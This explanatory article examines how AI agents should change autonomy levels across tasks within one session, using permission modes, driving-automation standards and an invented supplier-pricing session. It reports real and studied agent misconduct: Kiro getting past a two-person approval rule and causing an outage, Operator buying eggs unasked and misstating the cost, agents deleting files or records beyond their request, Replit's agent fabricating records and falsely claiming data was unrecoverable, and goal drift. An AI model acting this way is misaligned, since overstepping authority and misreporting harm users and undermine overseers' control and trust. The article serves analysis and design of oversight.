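# Task boundaries and changes of autonomy level within a single AI agent session

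## Agents, sessions and levels of autonomy

An AI agent is software that carries out work for a user by acting in a computer environment, for example by opening web pages, changing files, running programs and sending messages. An AI model chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. A general-purpose agent can do all of this in one run, but its user may be comfortable letting it read anything and much less comfortable letting it write to customers unsupervised. The agent's autonomy therefore has to change as the work changes, and the user has to be able to tell that it has changed. Pilots had a similar problem with autopilots that switched between flight modes, and some of them lost track of what the aircraft would do next.

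Researchers disagree about what qualifies as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the inconsistency back to the 1970s and find it in the definitions that leading companies use today. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the work the user no longer has to do. Anthropic emphasizes control. In its definition, a large language model (an AI model that takes in and produces text) directs its own process and use of tools. These differences matter in practice. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to send a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do on its own.

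A broader definition of an agent is more useful for discussing autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions in it. This definition leaves open how independently the system acts, so it can apply at different levels of autonomy. The paper defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. That can be another AI agent, but in what follows it is a person.

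### Tools, steps and sessions

A *tool* is software the agent uses to act on its environment, such as a web browser, a file editor or a connection to an email account. A *tool call* occurs when the model's output triggers a tool to run. A *step* is one action by the agent, such as opening a page, changing a file or sending a message. One step is usually one tool call, and a product can pause the agent just before the call to ask the user a question.

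A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, from the user's first request until the user or the agent ends it. During a session, the user can correct the agent or ask for something more without starting a new one. A session's steps fall into tasks, each serving a purpose the user would recognise and could have asked for separately.

Sessions now include several tasks because agents can complete longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, and 35% of those needing four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. These hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also measures task length this way.

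### Five roles for the user

An agent's *autonomy level* is how much it may do before it must involve the user. Feng and colleagues treat the level as something developers decide, and distinguish it from capability and agency, which people often confuse with it. A very capable agent operates at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before every action. Agency, as they use the term, is the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator, and runs all day in the background without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent has a lot of agency but little autonomy if it can use a browser, a code editor and a file system but must stop regularly for the user's opinion.

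Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that autonomy can vary independently, they hold the model, the tools and the request constant. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers code completions once the user starts working on the data. It takes no action unless the user invokes it or approves its suggestion.

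A *collaborator* shares the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the jobs. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can alter the agent's work or take it over at any point.

The user may lose that ability to take over when they become a *consultant*. The agent now does most of the planning and execution, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which part of the literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and request changes, but must let the agent make them.

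A user in the *approver* role hears from the agent only when it is blocked, for example because it lacks a password, has reached a dead end or needs a signature for a consequential action. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent would ask a consultant an open question about what the final report should contain, but it would propose a casual, bullet-pointed document for an approver to accept or reject. Before the work starts, the user can also specify which actions require approval, such as any encounter with a login screen.

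At the highest level of autonomy, the user is an *observer* who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but has no other way to intervene. The agent works around every obstacle by itself.

Users approve actions both as operators, at the lowest of the five levels, and as approvers, at the fourth, so a user who sees a request for approval cannot infer the agent's level from it. The levels differ in how much the agent has done since its last request. An operator made the plan and is confirming its next step, whereas an approver may be seeing the only action out of fifty that a rule or the agent's own judgement flagged as consequential. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identifying such actions reliably is an unsolved problem, and they also worry that disengaged approvers will approve every request without checking it.

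The framework also assigns only one level to each agent, which is a limitation when an agent does several kinds of work. Feng and colleagues classify products this way (OpenAI's Operator makes its user a collaborator, Google's Gemini Deep Research a consultant, and the coding agent Devin an approver), and each of their worked examples stays at one level throughout. They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool for manipulating a database would have to renew the certificate, since the new tool changes when the agent has to ask for approval. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover an agent that reads web pages for an hour and then opens an email account it had access to from the start, because the agent has acquired no new tool.

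### Permission modes

Commercial products implement autonomy levels through a *permission mode*, a setting that determines which steps need the user's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has six, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. In manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs approval for most other actions, including most that reach the network. Accept-edits mode also allows changes to files in the working folder and common file commands. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, and normally cannot edit the user's source files until the user approves it. Auto mode allows every action subject to review by a second AI model, the classifier, instead of the user. The other two modes suit automated set-ups. One blocks any action the user has not approved in advance, and the other skips nearly all checks. In current versions,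 auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so a user who has never changed the setting may well already be running the agent at a high level of autonomy.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval. The first limits the files and network connections open to the agent. The second, the approval policy, determines whether the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits, or never asks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can also ask before using a connector (a link to an outside service) if the connector marks the call as having side effects, and it always asks if the connector marks the call as destructive.

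A permission mode covers only part of an autonomy level. It determines who approves what, but has little bearing on who plans the work or whose preferences shape it, which is most of what separates a collaborator from a consultant. There is some overlap, since plan mode gives the user a say in the plan and auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

A permission mode is set for a session and enforced at each step, which matters when the session contains mixed work. Anthropic defines a mode by what the agent may do "in a session" without asking, and the user can switch modes while the session runs. The software that Anthropic supplies to developers applies the active mode to every tool call. The mode makes no reference to the task, which is larger than a step and smaller than a session, and is the unit a user is likely to have in mind when deciding how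 far to trust the agent.

### A session in twelve steps

This difficulty arises in ordinary office work. For example, a user asks an agent to find out which suppliers have changed their prices, update the price sheet and tell the sales team. There are three suppliers at first. The user wants the agent to research freely, report after it edits files, and ask before it does anything with email.

| Step | What the agent does | Kind of work | What the user wants |
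|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the current price sheet to see the old prices | Research | Act freely |
| 2 | Opens the first supplier's website | Research | Act freely |
| 3 | Opens the second supplier's website | Research | Act freely |
| 4 | Opens the third supplier's website | Research | Act freely |
| 5 | Opens a price list that the third supplier has posted there | Research | Act freely |
| 6 | Enters the new prices in the sheet | Files | Act and report |
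| 7 | Adds a note to the sheet on what changed | Files | Act and report |
| 8 | Deletes an old copy of the sheet, which nobody mentioned | Files | Act and report |
| 9 | Drafts an email about the new prices | Email | Ask first |
| 10 | Sends the email to the sales team | Email | Ask first |
| 11 | Answers an outside supplier's question, which nobody requested | Email | Ask first |
| 12 | Looks up a fourth supplier, after the user asks about it | Research | Act freely |

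The user's three wishes all fit best within one of the five roles, that of approver, with different conditions for different work: research needs no approval, file work needs none if a report follows, and every email needs approval. Even the wish for the agent to act freely does not make the user an observer, because an observer cannot redirect the agent, as this user does before step 12. A scale that runs from operator to observer is too coarse to distinguish the three wishes, even though this user cares most about whether the agent asks before sending an email or mentions it afterwards.

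No single permission mode does what the user wants either. Suppose the session runs in Claude Code, with a connector for the email account. In auto mode the research goes smoothly, but at step 10 the classifier decides for the user whether the email can be sent. It would probably let the email go out without a prompt, because the user did ask the agent to tell the sales team. Accept-edits mode would ask the user before sending the email, but also before opening the supplier websites. A patient user could get close by choosing accept-edits mode and adding a rule that approves web pages in advance. However, such rules apply to tools, so a rule added for price research would also approve web pages for anything else the agent does later in the session.

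Step 8 shows that a mode that gives the agent more freedom overall can still be stricter about a particular action. Accept-edits mode automatically approves deletions in the working folder, so the agent would delete the old copy without a prompt. Auto mode gives the agent more freedom in almost every other respect, but by default its classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began, and it might well block this deletion. A user who chose accept-edits mode as the more cautious option would lose the file.

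The agent may reach step 10 without having asked the user a single question. If the level that applied at the start of the session still holds, the agent sends the email as freely as it opened the websites. If it treats the email as the last part of updating the price sheet, it sends the email and reports afterwards. If it recognises that email is a different task, it asks first. The *level in force* is the level that actually governs the agent's next step, and the *believed level* is the one the user thinks governs it. At step 10, the user may not know which of the three levels is in force.

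## Where one task ends and the next begins

Whether the agent should ask before it sends the email at step 10 depends partly on whether the email is a separate task, and that depends on the user's purposes. The point at which the agent stops working on one task and starts another is called the *task boundary*. Software cannot observe the user's purposes, so it must infer the boundary from the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and whatever the agent writes about its plans.

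### Four possible criteria

A task boundary might fall when the user makes a new request, the purpose of the work changes, the agent starts using a new tool or resource, or its actions begin to have a new kind of effect on the world.

A new request is the easiest sign of a new task to detect, because it arrives as a message. The supplier session has only one new request after the start, just before step 12. By this criterion, steps 1 to 11 are a single task, although the user's first message asked for several things. Many messages also only correct or clarify earlier ones, and others return to old work. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, the agent works on part of a main programming task, then on each of four other unfinished tasks, then on the main task again, all in one session. Each request includes a folder path that shows which task is active, but office users rarely identify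 the task so clearly.

Agents can misread messages that don't ask for any change. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. The agents still changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions with Kimi K3, 15 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 with GPT-5.6 Terra. An AI judge produced these counts, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person did not count as a real change.

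A task boundary is closest in meaning to a change of purpose, but purposes are nested. Entering a price is part of updating the sheet, which is part of keeping the sales team informed. Requiring a task to be something the user could have asked for separately helps less than it seems to, because a user could ask separately for almost anything, including opening one website. *HISR* (2026), which has a language model divide finished runs in simulated households into stages, shows how broadly a boundary can be defined. Its instructions count a change of high-level intention, intermediate goal or strategy as a boundary, as well as a significant event in the environment, such as finding the object the agent was looking for.

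Software can detect from the tool call itself when an agent uses a new tool or a new resource, meaning whatever the tool acts on, such as a website, a file or an account. This works well at step 9, when the agent first touches the email account, but badly at step 2, when the agent moves from the price sheet to a supplier's website and is still doing the same research. A web browser is harder still, because the same browser can read a page, fill in a form and spend money.

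The remaining criterion is an action's consequences. Reading a page normally changes nothing, editing a file changes the user's own property, and sending an email affects other people. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) applies a version of this criterion to web agents. It has a model predict which commitments an action would create, such as a purchase, a subscription or the sharing of data, and then judge whether the user's task authorised each one. The model must cite words from the user's request for any authorisation it claims. This is a good way to check an action, but it doesn't settle where a task ends, because a purchase the user asked for creates a commitment and still belongs to the task.

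### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the four criteria to steps 7 to 11 of the supplier session and to two other cases. Each row shows whether a boundary falls just before the action.

| Action | New request? | New purpose? | New tool or resource? | New kind of effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7: adds a note to the price sheet | No | No | No | No |
| Step 8: deletes an old copy of the sheet | No | Arguable | Only a different file | Yes |
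| Step 9: drafts an email to the sales team | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step 10: sends it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Step 11: answers an outside supplier | No | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Bug fix: deploys the corrected code | No | Arguable | Usually | Yes |
| Eggs: places the order | No | Arguable | Only the saved card | Yes |

Step 7 is the only step on which all four criteria agree. For the email to the sales team, the purpose and tool criteria put the boundary before the agent drafts the message, whereas the effect criterion puts it before the agent sends it. A user who wants the agent to ask before it does anything with email would prefer the earlier boundary, but someone worried only about unwanted messages would prefer the later one, which also avoids a prompt if the agent abandons the draft.

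Step 11 is harder to catch. The agent has just sent one email and now sends another from the same account, so the tool is the same and, on a simple reading, the effect is too. The request came from the supplier, not the user. The purpose has changed, and so has the audience, since this message leaves the company. An effect criterion would catch this only if it distinguished colleagues from outsiders.

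Bug fixes cause trouble because "fix the bug" can mean two things. A programmer may consider the job done when the corrected code passes its tests, but a customer sees no improvement until somebody deploys the code, that is, installs it on the live system. Deployment is therefore either the last part of the fix or a separate task with much larger consequences. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Kiro, an Amazon agent, had a bug to fix. Kiro was running with the high-level permissions of an engineer. It got around a rule that two people must approve any change to the live system, and caused an outage of about thirteen hours in a cloud service in mainland China. The approval rule suggests that the engineers regarded changing the live system as a separate decision, however the agent interpreted its assignment. *When AI Agents Fail,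 People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), an essay rather than a study, argues more generally that users authorise tasks, but products check individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. This is the mismatch shown in the table.

The egg purchase is better documented than most cases because it happened to a journalist, Geoffrey Fowler, who described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged in to his grocery accounts for it, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, Mercato, but the minimum order was $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart instead. He walked away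 from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, which included $13.19 for the eggs and the rest for delivery, fees and a tip. It reported the purchase afterwards, with the wrong total.

Fowler's only later message before the purchase was a clarification, so a boundary at each new message would have fallen in the wrong place. A boundary at the new resource would have too, because Operator was still comparing prices when it opened Instacart. Whether the purchase served a new purpose is debatable. Somebody who wants to know about eggs he "can have delivered" probably means to order some eventually, but Fowler had asked only for a price, and people often do that without wanting to buy yet. A boundary at the change of effect falls exactly where he wanted Operator to stop. OpenAI's rules already used that criterion,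 requiring Operator to get confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase or an email. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask.

The egg case supports using the effect criterion to decide when to stop and ask, but it also shows that an agent may not apply it. The criterion doesn't work as a definition of a task boundary, because it would split the email to the sales team into two tasks. Purpose defines the boundary, and requests, tools and effects are evidence of it. Of these three, effects deserve the most attention from a product designer, because mistakes about them harm the user most.

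### Subtasks, enlarged scope and drift

A *subtask* is part of the work that a larger task requires. Opening the third supplier's price list at step 5 is a subtask of the price research. One way to tell a subtask from a separate task is to ask whether the user would still want the work if the rest of the task fell through. The user wouldn't want the price list opened if the research were cancelled, but might well want the sales team to hear about the new prices even if the sheet were locked. The test is rough and depends on knowing the user, but it gives the usual answer for steps 5 and 10.

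*Scope enlargement* occurs when an agent does more than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that falls outside what the request explicitly or implicitly permits, and that either changes something or reads a sensitive location. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some live passwords. In one run, Claude Code deleted all five items. The request, purpose, tool and kind of effect were the same for deleting the rubbish and deleting the passwords, so there would be no task boundary between the two under any of the four criteria.

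A boundary and an enlargement can therefore occur separately or together. The email to the sales team starts a new task within the scope of the request. Deleting the passwords goes outside that scope without starting a new task, and the reply to the outside supplier at step 11 starts a new task outside the scope.

Whether an agent enlarges the scope of its task depends heavily on how much the user spells out. When Qu and colleagues removed only the paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Across their 500 scenarios, the agent framework OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5% depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. These rates probably exceed those in ordinary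 use, because both projects designed their scenarios to tempt agents to overstep, but they show that an agent can complete the right task and still go beyond it.

*Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language model agents, defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measure it by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund whose goal is profit, while messages and news pressure them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score is 0 if all the money is in investments that suit the goal and 1 if all of it is in investments that work against it. Of the models they tested, all but the small and older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps. Several of these drifted, however, when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. When the score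 rises gradually, there is no natural point at which one task ends and another starts, so any threshold would be arbitrary.

Some agents in the same experiments failed in the opposite way, carrying on as before when their goal changed at a definite point. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions from profit to low emissions, without sending a message about it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering did much better. Newer models may well have improved, but product designers shouldn't assume that an agent notices every change in its assignment.

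### How well people agree

There is little point in asking software to find the boundaries between activities unless people agree on where they are. Psychologists study this with event segmentation tasks, in which participants watch a film and press a button whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes a common way to score how closely each viewer agrees with the group. Researchers divide the film into one-second intervals, calculate the proportion of viewers who marked a boundary in each, and correlate each viewer's marks with those proportions. They then rescale the correlation to between 0 and 1 to allow for viewers who marked unusually many or few boundaries.

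*Dynamic data visualizations as events* reports mean agreement of 0.64 and 0.61 on a scale of this kind in two groups that watched animated maps. Participants agreed moderately well, and better than chance, on where the boundaries were. They hardly agreed on how many there were, marking an average of 11 per animation with a standard deviation of nearly 10.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about how finely people divide an activity. Researchers have found that when one group divides an activity coarsely and another finely, the coarse boundaries tend to coincide with fine ones. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, a separate group of people gave higher strength ratings to the boundaries that more viewers had marked. This is fairly encouraging for agents, because strong boundaries are presumably where a user would want a different autonomy level. However,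 the participants were watching films and maps, and had no accounts or files at stake.

Companies that analysed search logs usually assumed that a new task had begun after a certain period without a query. Jones and Klinkner's *Beyond the Session Timeout* (2008) compared this rule with real sessions that human editors had divided into tasks. The rule never exceeded 70% precision at any pause length, while a trained classifier identified fine-grained boundaries with up to 92% accuracy. The editors also found that 17% of tasks were interleaved with others and 20% had a hierarchical structure. A list of start and end points therefore could not describe every session, even though search queries are short statements of what a person wants and so are easier to divide into tasks than an agent's actions.

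### Finding boundaries in agent runs

Recent work on agents mostly divides up finished runs, and mostly looks for stages within one task. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with human judgement, using 405 runs by coding agents in which people had marked 2,948 stages. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, read each complete run, marked every point at which the agent's responsibility changed, and revised its marks until it had no more changes to make.

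Codex's score depends on the measure. Zheng and colleagues use F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A perfect match scores 1. Codex scored 0.764 on whether it kept together the steps that people had grouped together, but only 0.480 on whether it placed boundaries in exactly the same places as people did. Most of the errors came from dividing the work too finely. Such errors are tolerable for a reader who wants to know roughly what an agent spent its time on, but a product that changes the autonomy level at each boundary needs the exact step.

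The right level of detail also varies with the material. When Zheng and colleagues gave Codex the same instruction for a different set of runs, in which agents operate a desktop computer, it divided the runs too coarsely and the grouping score fell to 0.448. A simple statistical classifier trained on human labels for that set reached 0.816. Other systems set the level of detail in advance. HISR tells its model to prefer more and shorter segments. *FileGram* (2026), which divides records of file activity into episodes such as surveying documents and then drafting a report, aims for two to five episodes per record. These choices are reasonable for their purposes, but neither shows how many tasks there were.

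In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) had software-repair agents mark their own boundaries by declaring each new hypothesis about the cause of the problem when they adopted it. The declarations added 9.8% to the text the agents wrote. Wei then hid the declarations in 13 runs and tried to find the 40 boundaries from the commands and their outputs alone. Wei placed 62 marks and matched 24 boundaries to within one step, against 11.5 expected by chance. If a product had asked the user a question at each mark, 38 of the 62 questions would have come in the middle of a phase, and 16 real changes would have passed without a question. Wei could not follow the code in detail, so an expert would probably do better. Cutting the run after every software test, a simple rule similar to the tool criterion, did no better than chance.

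### Why hindsight helps

A person or program reading a finished run can use later steps to interpret earlier ones. Operator's first visit to Instacart looks like the start of a purchase only to someone who knows that a purchase followed. While the agent is acting, the visit could equally be another price comparison. In Zheng and colleagues' test, Codex could also go back and change its marks, whereas a live detector has to decide before the next step.

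A detector could wait for more evidence, but it might then identify the new task too late. Suppose it needs two further steps to establish that step 9 started a new task. It would detect the change after step 11, when the agent had already emailed the sales team and answered the outside supplier, too late for anyone to approve those actions beforehand. At step 8, even a one-step delay is too long, because the first sign of the new activity is the deletion itself. Human observers are also late. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* subtracted 0.9 seconds from every key press to allow for reaction time. The researchers could make this correction afterwards because nothing in the film depended on the key presses.

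No study in this line of work has properly measured how much accuracy a detector for agents loses by running live. Zheng and colleagues included a method that processes each run turn by turn and sees only the past. It scored 0.650 for grouping and 0.257 for exact boundaries, well below Codex. But it used a model with only 3 billion parameters, so the gap may be due as much to model size as to the lack of hindsight. They do not report how many steps passed before either method detected a change. In Wei's data, actions matched the declared hypotheses best when the boundaries were moved two messages earlier, which hints that the original boundaries were late, but Wei did not test whether the difference was more than noise.

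Unlike an outside observer, an agent can announce a change before acting on it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent writes KEEP or SWITCH at every turn to show whether it is staying with its current subgoal. A product could use a similar signal for tasks and pause the agent before the first step of a new one. The paper's signal marks changes of subgoal, though, and an agent may change subgoals many times within what the user regards as one task.

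Relying on the agent to announce new tasks would also fail in the cases that matter most, when the agent has misunderstood what the user asked for. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, the user asked whether there was a better way to handle certain software builds. Kimi K3 noted that this was a question but that it "might be inviting a solution", and after some thought about the design it edited the file. An agent that reads the request this way would not announce a new task, because it would see the edit as part of what the user asked for.

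## Which task's level applies at a given step

Software that could find every task boundary would still need a rule for choosing the autonomy level at each step. It could keep the level the session started with, change it at each boundary, or let one approval carry over to later work. Car manufacturers have dealt with a simpler version of this problem, since a car may drive itself through a traffic jam and need a human driver again afterward.

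### How driving standards answer the question

The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a person could. The levels apply to *features*, such as cruise control or automated parking. Each feature has one level and, below Level 5, is meant to work only under certain conditions. The level at any moment is that of the feature engaged. The 2026 edition rewords the short descriptions of the levels but keeps this rule.

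One trip can therefore include several levels. J3016 gives the example of a car with two Level 1 features, adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and a Level 3 feature that does all the driving in motorway traffic jams. Someone commuting in this car might drive through town unaided at Level 0, use cruise control on the open motorway at Level 1, and switch to the traffic-jam feature at Level 3 when the traffic slows. The person's role changes with the level. Up to Level 2 they are the driver, even if the car is steering. At Level 3 they don't have to watch the road, but they must be ready to take over when the car signals them to.

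For this reason, SAE International distinguishes a car that has a Level 3 feature from a car that a Level 3 feature is currently driving. Feng and colleagues don't make this distinction for agents.

Changes of level in a car are also fairly easy to notice. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides when to turn a feature on or off, and it switches off immediately on request. A Level 3 feature works only in the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. When those conditions are about to end, it prompts the user to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds while they do so.

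This arrangement works because a car has only a few automated features, each becomes active at a distinct moment, and all do the same kind of task. J3016's levels cover steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. They don't cover choosing the destination or when to travel.

A general-purpose agent has none of these advantages. It may have only a few permission modes, but it can take on an unlimited variety of tasks, so nobody can assign a level to each one in advance. At step 9 of the supplier session, the agent makes a different tool call without anyone switching on an email feature. Its tasks also differ from each other much more than parking differs from motorway driving. The agent even makes decisions comparable to choosing the destination, as when it decides at step 11 that an outside supplier needs an answer.

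Frequent changes of level can annoy people even when the boundaries are clear. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 driving until recently worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched off, which disappointed customers. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its system from two models. High costs and slow regulation also contributed to these decisions, so it's hard to tell how much the interruptions mattered. Still, the supplier session would change level three times in twelve steps, which could be often enough to annoy its user.

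Some agents do come close to the arrangement in cars. Microsoft has one that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Its customers choose a level for each scheduled task and each trigger, which is an event that starts the agent. They can't choose one level for the whole agent, but a global setting limits how much autonomy any task can have. In Review mode the agent asks before it changes anything, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. A customer can therefore require approval for repairs to live systems but let the agent do its daily health checks alone. This works because the customer defines each task and chooses its level before the agent starts, whereas in the supplier session all three kinds of work arrived in one request.

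### Four rules for agents

An agent that handles mixed work could follow any of these rules:

- One level for the session. The level at the first step applies to every later step until the user changes it.
- The current task's level. Each step has the level that the user chose for the task it belongs to.
- The strictest level so far. Each step has the strictest level of any task the agent has started in the session, including the current one.
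- The current task's level with standing approvals. Each step has the level of its task, but if the user has already given a standing approval that covers the step, the agent goes ahead without asking.

For the user in the supplier session, "ask first" is the strictest level, followed by "act and report" and then "act freely". The table shows what happens if the agent attempts all twelve steps under each rule. A request counts even if the user refuses it, and an email counts as unapproved if the user had no chance to stop that particular message.

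| Rule | Steps at which the agent asks | Approval requests | Emails sent without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for the session, "act freely" | None | 0 | 2 |
| One level for the session, "ask first" | 1 to 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Current task's level, boundary recognised at once | 9, 10, 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Current task's level, new level starts only at step 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Strictest level so far | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 0 |
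| Current task's level, standing approval given at step 10 | 9, 10 | 2 | 1 |

The session is invented, so the figures only illustrate how the rules work. They would be very different in a session with more research or no email.

### The case for and against each rule

Keeping one level for the whole session is the simplest rule, and the only one that doesn't require the software to identify tasks. Letting the agent act freely throughout makes sense if it can't affect anything outside a closed test environment, one of the few situations where Feng and colleagues think their highest level of autonomy may be justified. In an office, the main objection is that a decision about web pages also covers the email account. The user was happy to let the agent research freely, but under this rule it also sends two emails without approval, one of them to another company. Choosing "act and report" for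 the session wouldn't help, since the reports would arrive after the emails had gone.

Although asking at every step means twelve requests, it is the only rule in the table that gives the user a chance to save the old price sheet at step 8, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting which steps will do harm. The other rules either let the agent do everything freely or treat the deletion as ordinary file work, so at best the user hears about it afterwards. However, nine of the twelve requests concern steps that this user didn't want to have to approve, and someone who has just approved seven harmless actions may well approve the eighth without reading it. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit this inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

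The current task's level matches the user's wishes best. The agent asks three times, always about email, and can act freely again when it returns to research at step 12. But the rule depends on detecting task boundaries during the session, which software can't yet do reliably. If the software needs one further step after step 9 to recognise the email task, the new level starts at step 11, when the agent has already emailed the sales team. The same delay wouldn't matter at step 6, because neither research nor file work needs approval. It wouldn't matter at step 12 either, because the user's message makes the new task obvious.

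The rule is also ambiguous when one task needs a tool that the user associates with another. Suppose the agent finds at step 12 that the fourth supplier sent its prices by email, so it has to open the mailbox to finish the research. The user let the agent research freely but also wanted it to ask before doing anything with email. J3016 deals with a similar problem by requiring any accurate description of a feature below Level 5 to include the conditions in which it works as well as its level. An agent's levels need conditions too, for example "research freely, but only on public websites". If two of the user's wishes still conflict, applying the stricter one is safer, and here it would only add one request for permission.

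Taking the strictest level so far makes it less important to detect the end of a task, because the agent still has to ask even if the software wrongly decides that the email work is over. Some extra caution may also be sensible for security, since by step 12 the agent has read a message from outside the company, which could contain text designed to redirect it. Over a long session, however, the rule ends up applying "ask first" to everything. If the user had wanted a hundred more web searches instead of one, the agent would have made a hundred more requests, and the user would probably have started a new session to escape them. The rule doesn't solve late detection either. If the software recognised the email task only at step 11, there would be two requests and one unapproved email.

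To apply the strictest level, software must also be able to rank the levels. SAE International treats even its own numbered levels as names, not as a ranking. This user's three wishes are easy to rank, but a product's permission modes may not be. In Claude Code, for example, neither accept-edits mode nor auto mode is stricter for every action. A product with modes like these would have to work out the strictest treatment separately for each action.

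Standing approvals reduce repetition, the biggest nuisance of a strict level. A user sending the same notice to thirty customers doesn't want to approve it thirty times. In the supplier session, a standing approval saves only one request and lets the agent write to an outside supplier unchecked. The user clicked "always allow" at step 10 for a message to colleagues, but the software recorded permission to send any email. An approval covering only messages to the sales team would bring back the third request and stop the unapproved email. Microsoft advises customers to watch what its agent proposes for two to four weeks before switching any trigger to Autonomous mode, and then to switch only the triggers whose proposals they consistently approve.

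For mixed work like this, the current task's level is probably the best starting point. In this session, the software could have recognised the email task at once from the agent's first use of the email account. If the agent had also been required to ask before any irreversible deletion, whatever the task, it would have made four requests and sent no unapproved emails, and the user could have saved the old price sheet.

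### Authorised tasks and permitted operations

These rules all apply to one step at a time, but steps that each seem acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Huang traces this to the mismatch between the tasks users authorise and the operations software permits, since nobody authorises the sequence of operations as a whole. Huang points out that a record could list forty-seven operations that a user approved but not what they were leading to.

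This could happen in the supplier session too. Suppose the price sheet also lists the discounts the company has negotiated with each supplier, and the outside supplier's question at step 11 is whether its prices are still competitive. The agent, which read the sheet at step 1 as the user wanted, drafts a reply that compares the discounts and asks for permission to answer a supplier the company has known for years. A user who doesn't read the draft closely would probably agree. Every operation would then have had permission, but the company would have told one supplier its competitors' terms. Asking for permission at all twelve steps would prevent this only if the user noticed what the reply contained.

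Huang's main example supports the argument less well. An investor was using Replit's coding agent to build a software prototype on top of a database of contacts, and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, added 4,000 fake user records, and told him wrongly that the lost data couldn't be recovered. Huang attributes this to many operations that nobody challenged. But mass deletion is dangerous whatever comes before it, so requiring the agent to ask before deleting records could have prevented the loss without any analysis of the sequence. The leaked discounts are harder to prevent, because reading a spreadsheet and answering a supplier are both routine.

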